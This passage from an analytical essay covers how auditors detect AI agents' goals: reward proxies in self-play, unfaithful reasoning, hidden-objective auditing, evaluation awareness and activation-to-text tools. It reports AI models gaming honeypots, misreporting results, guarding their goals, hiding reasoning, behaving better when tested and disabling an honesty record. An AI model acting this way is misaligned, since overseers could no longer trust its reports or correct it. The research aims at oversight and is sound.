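*SIMA 2* (2025) presents a DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's language model, and can explain its reasoning and talk with the user while it plays. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing. It can then practise without these recordings. One Gemini model sets a task, the agent attempts it, and another model scores the attempt. Some of this practice is in realistic-looking worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive scene from a description or an image.

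In XLand, a formula determined the reward exactly. SIMA 2's reward during this practice is a score from another model, so the agent could learn the proxy goal of making the task look done. For example, an agent told to put out a campfire might learn to turn away from it if the scoring model tends to accept an image with no fire in it. In an ordinary game, an auditor could compare the score with the game's own record of whether the fire is burning. Genie 3 generates images, so there may be no such record. The auditor could instead have people rescore a sample of attempts. Another Gemini model would be a poor substitute for them, since models with a common origin may make the same mistakes.

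### Asking the agent and reading its reasoning

Auditors can ask a language model why it acted, which they couldn't do with a capture-the-flag agent, but training shapes the model's answer just as it shapes any other output. The reasoning a model writes before acting is usually better evidence, because the model can use it to decide what to do.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model changed its answer to match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Finding a suspicious aim in a model's reasoning therefore gives an auditor a good lead, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the aim is absent.

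Newer models may be harder to check this way. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

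### Finding an objective that researchers had planted

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested auditing on a model whose goal they had chosen and trained into it. They first trained the model on invented documents about odd biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

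The model also exploited biases that it had only read about. Assuming it would do whatever reward models score highly therefore predicted its behaviour in new situations better than a list of trained habits would have. If we judge goals by how well they predict behaviour, this tendency counts as a goal.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find the goal. The successful teams searched the training data, probed the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into parts that are easier to interpret. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation also helped, because it revealed things there that it concealed when answering as the assistant.

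This is the clearest demonstration that an audit can identify a language model's goal, and it supports giving auditors more access than a chat window. But the teams knew they were in an auditing game, so they had good reason to expect something odd. The training data also described the biases in plain words, and a goal that arose through self-play would leave no such description. Absolute Zero's proposer does leave a record of every task it sets, but an auditor would have to infer the goal from thousands of small programs.

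Auditors may not need the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI auditors a tool that turns a network's internal activity into text. These auditors did better than other auditors at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

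### Automated audits of new models

Anthropic now has AI models do much of this work before a release. In an automated behavioural audit, one model puts the new model through many simulated situations, and another scores the transcripts for signs of misaligned behaviour. The company publishes the results in a system card, a report released with each major model. These audits test general-purpose models, so they provide evidence about how well the checks work on language models, but only indirect evidence about self-play.

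According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, it is the company's most aligned model to date on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Like an Elo rating, a better score shows how a model compares with earlier ones but does not identify its goals.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, does not rely on tests alone. It gives four reasons to doubt that its models have severe misalignment that shows up everywhere and that nobody has noticed:

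- Anthropic's experience with its earlier models
- its experience with training processes designed adversarially
- the particular training that the models received
- the results of its alignment assessment

Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies to inferences from behaviour alone, so adding knowledge of the training is the right response. But the third reason would be weaker for an agent trained by open-ended self-play, because the designers choose the training process without knowing which tasks and opponents it will produce.

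AI models with good audit results have still behaved unexpectedly. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company said it had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Lindsey writes that unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems has included cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the next system card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is still low.

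That card also includes a test for goal-guarding, which means acting to protect one's current goals from being changed by training. This problem did not arise with game-playing agents. If a model recognises that it is being trained and behaves as its trainers want in order to keep its goal, training in distinguishing worlds no longer corrects that goal, because the model does not act on it there.

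### When a model recognises the test

For the system card on Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed the audit transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness was connected to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the results:

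| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise grant, or it might comply because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

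*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect directly, using a honeypot, a task that deliberately leaves a tempting shortcut open. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added sentence said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

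There are two possible explanations for the added sentence's effect. Fable 5.2 may avoid shortcuts when it expects its work to be checked, or the sentence may have made clear that the user did not want the shortcut. To distinguish between them, an experimenter could try one prompt that rules out shortcuts without mentioning measurement, and another stating that nobody will look at the result. A model whose goal is to do the job properly should change its behaviour mainly in response to the first prompt.

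Some of peralice's other results suggest that Fable 5.2's good score on honeypots may partly reflect skill at spotting them. Across a wider set of honeypots, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. Yet it also exploited the flaws in a coding task that nobody had designed as a trap, and in some runs it misreported numbers that were in its own code.

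Recognition also undermines the statistics of random testing. If a model passed a thousand tests but recognised 430 of them and behaved well in those because it knew they were tests, only 570 would count, and the auditor's 95% upper limit on the failure rate would rise from about 0.3% to about 0.5%. That loss would be modest if the model recognised tests at random, but the tests that best expose a wrong goal contain a temptation, which makes them conspicuous. If the model recognises all of those, the other 570 may provide no evidence about its goal.

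One response is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated, a form of ablation. If the model then behaves worse, some of its good behaviour depended on believing that it was in a test. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that such edits increased misaligned behaviour in some tests. As with the Sokoban network, auditors need to compare these edits with random edits of the same size.

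### Turning internal activity into text

The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their AI auditors, called a natural language autoencoder, consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns a piece of the network's activity, which is a long list of numbers h, into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers:

h → description → ĥ

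Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, so the description has to carry information about the activity. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 is completing a rhyming couplet, and the description shows it planning to end on "rabbit" before it reaches the end of the line. In the model's pre-release audit, the tool revealed cases where it believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

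This method has an advantage over probes for auditing goals, because probes find only the facts that a researcher thought to look for. If a model's goal involved red pillars, a description might mention pillars even if no one had suspected that pillars were involved. But the method needs a network that can write, so it would suit SPIRAL's models and not AlphaStar.

The training rewards a description for being useful to the second copy, but does not directly reward it for being true. The two copies could in principle settle on wording that means something different to them than to a human reader. Even a true description shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses that information, an auditor could change "rabbit" to another word, have the second copy turn the edited description back into numbers, put those into the network and see whether the rhyme changes.

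Lindsey's December 2026 statement explains why Anthropic wants tools that look inside its models. The interpretability team had long aimed to explain fully how networks work, and it now prioritises research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy direct monitoring of internal activity because written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Investigations of unwanted behaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Descriptions of internal activity can be wrong, so an auditor can reasonably use them to find leads and to check a model's stated reasons, but should not clear a model because they look innocent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move away from full reverse-engineering that Google DeepMind's interpretability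 team had made a year earlier.

### Can open-ended systems be safe enough to pursue?

Researchers disagreed about this before language models made such systems practical. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe a tension between control and creativity. People run an open-ended search because it may produce things nobody planned, but this also means they can't be sure what it will produce. Tighter control makes the search safer but may prevent the unplanned results that make it worth running. They treat this tension as a set of research problems, and Clune later helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine.

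Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) are more insistent that the work should go ahead. The title of their paper, *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, states their main claim. They define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's T-th product after studying the first t. The system is open-ended if two things hold:

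- **Novelty:** for any fixed t, there are always later products with a higher expected error.
- **Learnability:** for any given product, the expected error falls as t grows.

Under this definition, if an agent's goal is whatever best predicts its behaviour, an audit of an open-ended system becomes less accurate as the system produces new agents. Learnability means that further study can restore its accuracy, but only if the auditors keep pace with the new agents.

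Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that systems which keep changing and extending themselves create poorly explored risks to alignment, predictability and control. They doubt that safety will keep pace by itself, and say developers must address these risks as they build such systems.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next if the benchmark leaves out something that matters. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept the full history of changes. They also suggest including safety in the score, and perhaps adding a part that the agents can't modify and that can halt the rest.

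Their own side experiment shows how hard the first suggestion is to carry out. Agents were scored on honesty about tool use, and one raised its score by disabling the record. A part that agents can't modify would have blocked that edit, but an agent could still find other behaviour that the check wrongly scores as honest, and it is more likely to do so if it can recognise the check.
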